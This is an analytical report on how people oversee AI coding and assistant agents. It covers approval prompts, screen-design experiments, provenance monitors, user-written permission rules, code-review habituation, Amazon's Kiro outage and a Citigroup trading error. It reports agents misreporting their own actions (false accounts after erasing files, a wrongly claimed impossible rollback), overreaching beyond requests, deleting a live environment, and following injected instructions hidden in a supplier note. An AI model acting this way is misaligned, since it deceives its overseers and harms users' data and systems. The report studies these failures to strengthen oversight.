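People may approve a harmful command because they are tired of prompts, in which case they need fewer requests, or because the prompt didn't show what the command would do, in which case they need a clearer screen. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so tiredness can't be the whole explanation.

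Public complaints about agents suggest both causes, fatigue and uninformative prompts. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of their 290 reports of mishandled files. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fell in both groups). The larger number isn't proof that fatigue matters more, because we can't tell from these reports how users who had switched prompts off would have responded to informative ones. Zhong and colleagues also think that uninformative prompts are one reason people switch them off.

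### What a command line leaves out

The command "cargo build" compiles a program written in the programming language Rust. If the program depends on a package that an attacker has tampered with, compiling it also runs the package's own build script, which can read the user's login key for other machines and change the settings that load whenever the user opens a command line. The approval prompt accurately shows "cargo build" but not what the script does, so, as with "make clean && make", reading the command more carefully doesn't reveal the problem.

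Harmless actions can also look alarming. Zhong and colleagues asked the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file outside its project. Codex asked permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the edit and searched for the new word. The prompt also included an option to let Codex use the editing command "sed -i" without asking again, which would have allowed it to edit other files the same way.

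Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS asks the user to approve access to a file instead of a command. When the build script tries to read the key, the user sees which file it is trying to read and can refuse. On routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. A program answered the prompts in this test, so the result shows that software can ask fewer and more specific questions, but not that people answer them better.

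### The same request on four screens

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens on people. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

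The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. After two practice rounds, each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions in total. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means more demanding work.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median time per decision | Workload |
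|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The user's instruction and a full log in time order as well | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, linked and with a stated consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Volunteers with the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The screen left out what they needed to know, and fatigue can hardly explain the result, because they answered only 12 requests in a session of about 20 minutes. With the fullest screen, volunteers approved 37 fewer unsafe requests but also refused seven more legitimate ones. They were better at telling the two apart, with sensitivity (d′) rising from about 1.3 to 1.8 when calculated from the pooled answers, but they were also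 more likely to refuse requests in general.

The better screens took more effort to use. The median decision took about twice as long with the linked screen as with the short description, and participants rated the work as much more demanding. An office that adopted such a screen would have to give reviewers time to read it.

Hossain and colleagues put identical facts on the last two screens to separate the effect of arrangement from the effect of information. If the linked screen had also included a warning that the action broke the user's rule, any improvement could have come from the warning instead of the arrangement. The log already recorded that the agent had selected raw rows. The linked screen highlighted that entry and included text above the buttons explaining that the agent had built the attachment from those rows and would send it to the auditor. The volunteer still had to decide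 whether this violated the instruction.

The linked screen's arrangement may have helped, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked screen than with the log. The 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. Decisions were about five seconds faster. The facts in the log accounted for most of the improvement over the short description, 27 of the 37 unsafe approvals avoided.

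The linked screen gave no advantage when a violation depended on a connection across several steps, such as an agent copying salaries into a spreadsheet, using the spreadsheet to make a chart, and putting the chart in a public presentation. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation. With so few decisions, the equal results could also be due to chance.

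Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which makes the linked screen's drawbacks look smaller than they would be at work. If the same rates applied to 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, the linked screen would stop about three more harmful actions than the short description, but it would also block about 58 more legitimate ones and add nearly five hours of reviewing. The gain in harmful actions stopped and the number of legitimate ones blocked would probably both be smaller in practice, because people who rarely see a harmful request become less inclined to refuse.

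### Facts from the system, not from the agent

An agent may not accurately report what it has done. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of harm caused by agents. In the cases where the agent's reaction was recorded, it carried on as if nothing were wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time. Just after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. In the invoice example, the agent had followed an attacker's hidden instructions, so it might have described the raw rows as a summary.

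Users often distrust agents' accounts of what they are doing, but they need something to check those accounts against. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 62.6% doubted that agents did what they claimed to be doing. Many also struggled with the agent's record of its reasoning, and 42.1% sometimes skipped it or read less of it because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

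Hossain and colleagues take the facts from a recorder that the agent can't change, which logs each operation with its actual details and results. When the agent writes a file, the system marks the file as descended from everything that went into it, even if the agent copied only a little. So report.csv stays linked to the raw invoice rows whatever the agent names it. Before the file goes out, a monitor compares this history with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. Approval then applies only to the exact action on the screen.

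The monitor makes mistakes too. In a test on 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts on 120 legitimate actions. When the recorder captured only part of the agent's activity, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. A reviewer would then read an incomplete statement of the consequence and might trust it more than a bare command. The study gave volunteers only correct statements, so it did not test this problem. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include incorrect ones.

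The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In a test with two small language models as agents, blocking both violations and unknowns reduced the number of runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks. The volunteers with the linked screen approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests and refused 17 legitimate ones. The two tests used different cases, and the monitor's inventors designed both, so the results aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that when software can already recognise a violation, blocking it may work better than showing it to a person.

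A human reviewer is more useful when the software can't decide whether to allow an action. When the monitor had incomplete records and blocked every action it couldn't decide on, agents completed only 76.7% of the legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those actions to a reviewer and stating what evidence is missing.

A person may also know about a restriction that nobody wrote down. In the example of the agent tidying a customer database, the company asked it to remove customers who had left and said nothing about service contracts. A monitor that compared the deletion with those words would find no violation. The screen could still show the contracts, but only if someone had arranged for the system to look them up. A good screen for that deletion might contain the following, with an invented number of contracts:

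| What the reviewer needs | What the screen would show |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | "Remove customers who have left" |
| The exact action | Delete 40,000 rows from the live customer table |
| The consequence | 212 of these customers have a current service contract |
| The evidence and its gaps | A list of the 212 contracts, and a note that the system has not checked unpaid invoices |
| The means of recovery | Last night's backup, without any changes made today |

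The first four rows apply Hossain and colleagues' design principles. The last row follows a recommendation by Salerno and colleagues. Their interviewees considered both the type of action and whether they could undo it. One interviewee was wary of deletions and relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions, 69.2% said they were less likely to approve deletions than other requests.

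Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for irreversible ones. They did not test this. The recovery information has to come from the system rather than the agent, since Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

### Rules that mostly said "ask me"

If people decide badly at the prompt, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people in the United States with no professional software background. Each received $10 to supervise an agent that proposed 18 scripted actions during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The user's requests called for 11 of these actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach,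 actions beyond those requests, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model had sorted the actions in advance. It let eight run automatically and escalated ten, including all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, the last group wrote four rules covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could let the agent act automatically, make it ask first or forbid the action.

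| | Approve every action | Model escalates some | Rules set by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach carried out | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |
| Needed actions blocked | 5.9% | 3.1% | At least 2.9% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Yan concludes that user-written rules did not by themselves give stronger protection. The group with rules let through more overreach than either other group, although only the difference from approving every action remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The 2.9% in the table counts only the 11 needed actions that "never" rules blocked. Yan reports that completion of needed actions remained high in all three groups.

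The rules protected so little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask me first," which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and rules that allowed automatic action accounted for the other 15. People in this group approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw at those prompts.

That approval rate may be high partly because people who had forbidden a kind of action never received a request for it. But this can't explain the group's higher total, which also counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. Yan doesn't know why people with rules approved more. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already taken precautions. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much a system protects them.

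Overreach in this study was not always harmful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, participants approved 32% of the overreach prompts when they judged every action, 40% when a model escalated some, and 61% when they had written rules. The differences therefore don't depend on counting the call as overreach.

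These results also show the limits of a clearer screen. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Even so, 12 of the 34 people who judged every action let the agent read private messages that had nothing to do with its task. They are very unlikely to have misunderstood the request, but they may have thought the access was useful, or not cared because the messages belonged to an imaginary user.

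Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter either. Seven of the ten requests the model escalated were overreach, and participants knew that it escalated only uncertain cases. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than people who answered all 18 prompts did. This weakens the hope that people will examine requests carefully once software removes the routine ones. But answering ten prompts within a few minutes is a poor test of how someone would treat two or three a week.

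Choosing "ask me first" was reasonable for most categories. Forbidding all spending, for example, would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the unwanted insurance. A "never" rule for private information, however, would have stopped every overreach in that category without blocking anything the user needed. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose to decide later. Participants couldn't know in advance that none of the day's tasks would require private information.

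Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. The software could propose such a rule after repeated approvals for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of a real preference. A user who has been approving messages without reading them might confirm the rule the same way. Yan also suggests that, before users choose a rule, the screen show them typical actions that would prompt them for approval. A similar preview of what a narrower rule would allow might help here, if the user looks at it.

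A rule in everyday language also needs something to decide which actions it covers. Yan built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools into categories based on their descriptions. In simulations of "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The 120 test tools included deliberately difficult ones, so these are not everyday error rates. Yan had checked the categories used in the participants' rules by hand, so the weaknesses in the table don't include the classification errors that a real product would add.

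### From 12 prompts to several hundred

Practitioners' accounts suggest that both fatigue and poor information affect their decisions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and not reading any of the agent's work. Another reported often approving requests without much thought when in a rush. These are again self-reports from volunteers, whom the researchers found through professional contacts and social media.

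A better screen won't help someone who has no time to read it. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. The linked screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of 33 seconds, too long to use properly at that pace. An organisation would first have to cut the number of requests, for example by isolating the agent or automatically allowing actions that are easy to reverse.

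None of these studies tested an improved screen over hundreds of prompts. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers judged 12 requests each, and Yan's participants saw at most 18. Some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50, but those were ordinary prompts. It is therefore unknown whether people would still read a statement of consequences at the two-hundredth prompt. Habituation research suggests that their attention would decline, though perhaps more slowly than with a fixed warning, because the statement changes with each action.

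The small samples weaken some of the conclusions, but the gap of 31 percentage points between the short description and the linked screen is probably not due to chance. With 20 people per group, the gap would be about twice its standard error even if each volunteer had given the same answer to all six unsafe requests. It is harder to say how large the gap would be among paid employees reviewing their own company's data, who would have more to lose from a mistake but would also see far fewer unsafe requests and have other work waiting.

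In Yan's comparison, 19 of the 35 people in the group with rules were not randomly assigned, because Yan added participants only to that group after the first round of recruitment. The result was similar without those 19 people. The rest of the group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action, compared with 20 points in the full sample. A bigger limitation is that the day was scripted, so nobody's money or messages were at stake.

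A study could compare the linked screen with the log under realistic conditions, but it would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, it would need about 450 unsafe requests per screen. If each participant saw only one unsafe request among 200 prompts, the study would need about 900 people, fewer than Anthropic recruited. At 33 seconds a prompt, each would work for almost two hours.

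## Reviewing code written by agents

Unlike most permission prompts, a pull request lets people read the whole change and test it before it takes effect, as happened with myNetwork. But agents write code much faster than people can read it, so a reviewer who has the authority to reject a change may not have time to find what is wrong with it.

### What tests check and what reviewers check

Automated tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with answers specified beforehand. For the agent tidying a customer database, a test might create one customer who ordered last month and another who last ordered three years ago, run the clean-up code, and check that only the second was deleted. A computer can run thousands of these tests after every change. If the project's software blocks code that fails from being merged, the tests act as a technical barrier.

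Tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. For example, code that deletes customers who have a current service contract will pass if no test covers those customers. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. A human reviewer should ask whether the change does what the company needs, whether the tests cover the cases that matter, and whether the code creates a security hole.

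Code review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, as He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Someone who has read a change can repair it more easily if it fails. A reviewer who approves a change without reading it misses this benefit, even when the code is perfect.

### The same reviewers over seven months

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar change over months among people who review agents' code. They used AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). The reviews span 207 days in 2025. Yu and colleagues selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

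A GitHub review can approve a change, request changes or only comment. The approval rate is the share of reviews that approve. Most of the other reviews only commented, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the other 70%.

| Measure | Reviews compared | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | First and second half of each person's reviews | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Requests for changes | First and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
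| Comments on specific lines, per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | First and last tenth | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median time from submission to review | First and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these results best. Overall, reviewers approved more and commented less, with the drop in comments concentrated among those whose approval rates rose.

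That last pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because GitHub lets reviewers approve without writing anything but requires a comment if they neither approve nor request changes. Reviewers who approve more often will therefore tend to write less, even if they read just as carefully. The longer wait is also hard to interpret, because it includes the hours before a reviewer looked at the pull request, and nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading.

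### Better agents, easier tasks or different people

If the agents' code improved during 2025, reviewers would have been right to approve more of it and comment less. All four agents in the main comparison (Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor) received updates that year. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality over time, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out better code as the explanation.

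Yu and colleagues tried to test whether approvals rose because reviewers had changed or because an agent had improved. They looked at 108 people who had reviewed code from more than one agent. If one agent had improved, approvals should have risen mainly for that agent. Among reviewer-agent pairs with at least five reviews, approvals rose by 9.4 percentage points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. However, approvals fell by 10.3 points across the ten pairs for Cursor. Yu and colleagues warn that the comparison has too little data to give a reliable answer. It covers only 75 pairs, and at most two of them allow a direct comparison within the same reviewer and agent.

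The rises are no longer similar in the larger group of all repeat reviewers with enough reviews of a given agent. Approvals there rose by 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and the last two rises could be chance. Even equal rises for all three agents wouldn't rule out better code as the cause, since competing agents can improve at the same time.

Another comparison was between agents' code and code written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, approval rates were 30.7% for agents' code and 37.8% for human code. By June, the approval rate for agents' code was 10 percentage points higher than for human code. This counts against reviewers having become more lenient about all code, but improvements in the agents would produce the same pattern.

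Easier tasks might also explain some of the rise. The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed flat, but size is a poor measure of difficulty. Thirty lines of documentation are easier to approve than thirty lines that handle payments. Developers may also learn which jobs an agent does well, and their approval rates would then rise with experience. Yu and colleagues found such a rise when they tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. They can't have separated the two very precisely, because the median person did 17 reviews and experience increases with the date.

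A changing pool of reviewers can't account for the rise from 30.1% to 36.8%, because the same 400 people appear in both halves. It might account for part of the larger rise that Yu and colleagues emphasise, 14.5 points between the first and last tenth of reviews. If they formed the tenths by how many reviews someone had already done, the last tenth would come mostly from the people who did the most reviews. The sample also leaves out anyone who stopped reviewing agents' code after fewer than ten reviews, and those people may have been the strictest.

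Research on other public projects doesn't settle whether people neglect agents' code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people, although all five agents' requests merged faster. Even if average attention is high, repeat reviewers could still be paying less attention over time. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without any explicit review.

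*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. In projects active throughout the period, their rate fell only from around 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to about 40%, so some of them were evidently merging a lot of unreviewed code already.

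I think habituation is a plausible explanation, but it is unproven. Testing it would require planting known defects in agents' pull requests and checking whether the same reviewers catch fewer of them after six months. The approval rate can't settle the question, for the same reason that a 97% approval rate for permission prompts couldn't.

### Twice the output at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues studied 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. The company attributed about 90% of the new pull requests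 to AI.

The total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The average load per reviewer therefore roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Some kinds of human work increased, which these percentages don't show. The following table applies the percentages to every 100 pull requests at the start and to the 310 that replaced them.

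| Human review | At the start | In April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that reviewers commented on grew roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. An approval without comment can still follow a careful reading. But the number of changes that no person other than the author reviewed grew about ninefold, partly because the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the study.

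He and colleagues also compared AI-written and other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, people were equally likely to review both kinds, but the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The thinner review at this company therefore seems more likely to result from volume, since it affected both kinds of code, than from reviewers trusting agents too much.

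None of this showed up in the number of merged pull requests, the company's chosen measure of success. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed and warns that using them as targets could do harm. Terkowitz also says they correlate well with the results that matter to Amazon, so a company might reasonably keep counting them, but it would also need to count the changes that nobody reads.

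### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) declined slightly. The merge rate stayed fairly flat, slipping from 91% to 85%. A stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because lenient reviewers would also keep it high by letting bad code through.

Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge, when the code is in use. If thinner review had let through a flood of changes that immediately broke the product, developers would probably have reverted many of them. The flat rate is decent evidence against that. But it depends on more than the number of errors:

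revert rate = share of changes with an error × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors that developers revert

Suppose 1% of changes contain a serious error, people notice 30% of the errors, and developers revert half of those noticed. The revert rate is 0.15%. If the share of changes with errors doubles to 2%, but people notice only 15% of the errors because fewer of them know the code, the revert rate is still 0.15%, but the number of unnoticed errors per 10,000 changes rises from 70 to 170.

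Developers can also fix an error with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times at the usage levels of April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixed new errors or old ones. They checked whether developers opened more fixes within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-written code. Developers did, but they also opened more new features, by nearly the same amount, so it isn't clear that repairs made up a larger share of their work. This check would miss fixes by a developer's colleagues and errors that took a month to surface.

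Even if the error rate hadn't changed, 3.1 times as many changes would contain 3.1 times as many errors. For a company whose customers suffer from each serious error, that total matters more than the rate. Security holes are especially unlikely to show up in reverts, since code with a hole can work correctly for everyone except the person it eventually harms.

### Six changes a day

Suppose a reviewer has two hours a day for code review and needs 20 minutes to understand a change, so she can review six changes a day. If agents help her colleagues submit twelve, she can spend ten minutes on each, or she can keep spending 20 minutes and leave six for tomorrow.

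Halving her review time may cut the time she spends on each line by more than half, because the changes may also be bigger. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. If the changes she reviews grew that much, going from twenty minutes to ten would cut her time from about 34 seconds a line to about ten.

If she refuses to hurry, the queue grows by six changes every working day. After four weeks, 120 changes are waiting, and a new one won't reach the front for another four weeks. Unmerged code does no harm while it waits, but delaying an urgent repair might. Colleagues will also press her to go faster. At the company in the study, among changes that a human reviewed with comments, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the worst point, compared with about 63 before the surge. Waiting times for all changes later fell, mostly because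 more of them skipped this kind of review.

The company could give her four hours for review, but she would have two fewer for her own work. It could also limit how many pull requests each colleague's agents may have open, which would keep her reviews thorough, but it would lose some of the extra output. Or it could let her spend more time on the riskier changes. If three of the twelve affect payments or customer data, spending 20 minutes on each of those leaves an hour for the other nine, or just under seven minutes each. Automated review could replace hers for some of those nine.

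Spending the time unevenly only works if someone has correctly identified the three risky changes. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review, setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and tracking which code people no longer read. They didn't test these measures. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by one person. Rotation might help with habituation, but it doesn't give reviewers more time, and a reviewer new to the code probably needs more than 20 minutes.

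### Amazon's outages and the reported sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing such a rule.

The dispute began with an earlier outage in December 2025, when a tool that helps Amazon Web Services customers track their costs went down for 13 hours in one region. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro then deleted and recreated the environment in which the tool ran. GeekWire attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It added mandatory peer review for access to live systems, among other safeguards.

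Both accounts can be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action that access controls wrongly allow. Correct permissions would have stopped the action. Peer review helps when someone has a good reason to need the access.

In early March, Amazon's shopping site failed for about six hours, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. The Financial Times reported four severe incidents in a week. A copy of its article on the discussion site SoylentNews quotes an internal note describing a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The article attributes the sign-off rule to Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the Financial Times viewed both versions of the document and reported that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

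Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. It said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports Amazon's statement that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

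Amazon does seem to have tightened review in some form. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems that required engineers to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the measures as "controlled friction" for high-impact areas. If the two-review rule applied to everyone, whether or not they used AI, NDTV's report and Amazon's denial could both be accurate. Alternatively, Treadwell may have proposed the narrower rule without Amazon ever adopting it.

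A sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have covered the incident Amazon describes, because the AI tool only gave the engineer advice and wrote no code. A broader rule for AI-assisted work might have covered it, and an experienced colleague might have known that the wiki was out of date. But engineers would have to declare each use of AI, which is hard to check once they use it for most of their work. Requiring review based on which system is at risk avoids that problem.

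Requiring senior engineers to sign off changes also leaves the reviewing to a few people. If eight junior engineers each submit three AI-assisted changes a day, two senior engineers who can each review six will fall 12 further behind every day. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January. The Financial Times reported that several engineers linked the cuts to a rise in urgent incidents, which Amazon disputes. Whatever caused the outages, a company that loses experienced engineers has fewer people who can review changes properly.

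There is no public evidence that either form of extra review worked. Amazon doesn't appear to have published incident counts from before and after the 90 days, the number of changes reviewers refused, or how long reviews took. A drop in outages alone would prove little, because four severe incidents in a week is unusually many and the following weeks would probably have been better anyway. Amazon could compare severe incidents per 1,000 deployments in the 335 systems with those in similar systems outside the reset, but it would still have to separate the effect of the second reviewer from that of the other safeguards it introduced.

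## Warnings and hard limits in trading and medicine

Trading and medicine offer better evidence about warnings and limits than Amazon's outages. British regulators reconstructed one bank's failure almost to the second, and researchers in Philadelphia tested a near-hard limit in a randomised trial of nearly 2,000 hospital clinicians.

### 58 million in the wrong box

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk the bank had taken on from a client's trade in a world share index. The order program accepted either a dollar amount or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the program built a basket of 349 orders, each for a different share, worth $444 billion in total.

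Two regulators later fined the London business £61.6 million between them for failings that included this trade. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) shows that the trader did check the size of the basket. One field on the screen normally multiplied the units by their price, but the price feed was down and the program used a price of −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader expected to see 58 million. Other fields gave the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

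A warning window then opened with 711 messages. It displayed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could proceed without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the messages reported hard limits and the other 646 were soft warnings. The window had one button to cancel everything and another to override the soft warnings. The trader clicked the override button, which dismissed all the soft warnings at once. The hard limits still applied and cancelled every order above $2 billion or 200 million shares.

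The most relevant warning, meant to flag baskets worth more than $100 million in total, was at the bottom of the list. Because price data was missing, it showed only that the program could not find the basket's value.

A better window might not have been enough, because the next screen was short and clear, and the trader still clicked OK. It listed the 291 remaining orders and their total value of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale. Neither notice explains why the trader accepted it, but someone who has just seen the expected figure may treat a confirmation screen as a formality.

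| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard limits cancelled | 58 | $248bn |
| The trader sent on, after two screens | 291 | $196bn |
| The trading system rejected, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading algorithm accepted | 284 | $189bn |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
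| The bank had sold by then | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The last three amounts add up to $189 billion, so the figures for suspended and active orders probably leave out what the bank had already sold.

The bank sold less than 1% of the $189 billion, largely because the trader had chosen an algorithm that splits orders into small pieces and spreads them over the day. Automatic controls also suspended most of the orders, for example when the system was sending them too fast. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report to check a colleague's entry and saw that the bank had sold far too much. The cancellation went through at 09:10:30, after several attempts and almost 14 minutes after trading began. A European share index briefly fell by just over 4% during the sale, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

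Two teams were responsible for noticing such orders. The first, which usually monitored internal orders, was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. The desk was answering clients' questions about the falling market and did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team raised the alarm by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

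### Gaps in the hard limits

The hard limits stopped 56% of the basket by value, but they applied only to single orders. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had also had a limit on whole baskets, which stood at $4 billion, but London had none. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled all the orders.

Another limit compared each order with the share's usual daily trading volume. It too would have cancelled the whole basket, but it covered only orders sent straight to the market, and this basket went through the algorithm. A control that suspended trading when a share's price moved too far was also too weak, because Citigroup had loosened it from 5% to 15% in the volatile markets of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

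In another part of the business, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in 14 months without the approval the bank's policy required. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit, and the traders didn't know they needed approval. But a limit that traders can change themselves isn't a hard limit, even if the policy treats it as one.

Hard limits can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff switched off a redundant check, and a software bug disabled several other controls along with it, including one against repeated orders. In May an exchange noticed that the bank was generating about 600 orders a second for a single share, more than a million in all. The bank's risk teams had received no alert because the control that would have sent it was off. People therefore still need to check that hard limits work, but they can do this through occasional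 tests instead of at every order.

A size limit also has to be high enough to allow the largest legitimate order, so it blocks only errors larger than that. After the incident, Citigroup gave London a basket limit of $4 billion, about 69 times the sale the trader had intended. If a trader added an extra zero to that sale, the resulting $580 million basket would pass under the limit and trigger only the soft warning at $100 million, so catching the error would still depend on the trader.

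This case can't show how often soft warnings work, because regulators don't write notices about orders that a trader cancelled after reading a warning, and internal reviews in 2020 found that Citigroup did not monitor how often traders overrode warnings. Another incident suggests some alert fatigue. In November 2020, a trader on the same type of desk dismissed a warning that correctly described a fault in the orders, and explained that the warning window appeared frequently because of data and pricing problems.

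### Automated limits before an order is sent

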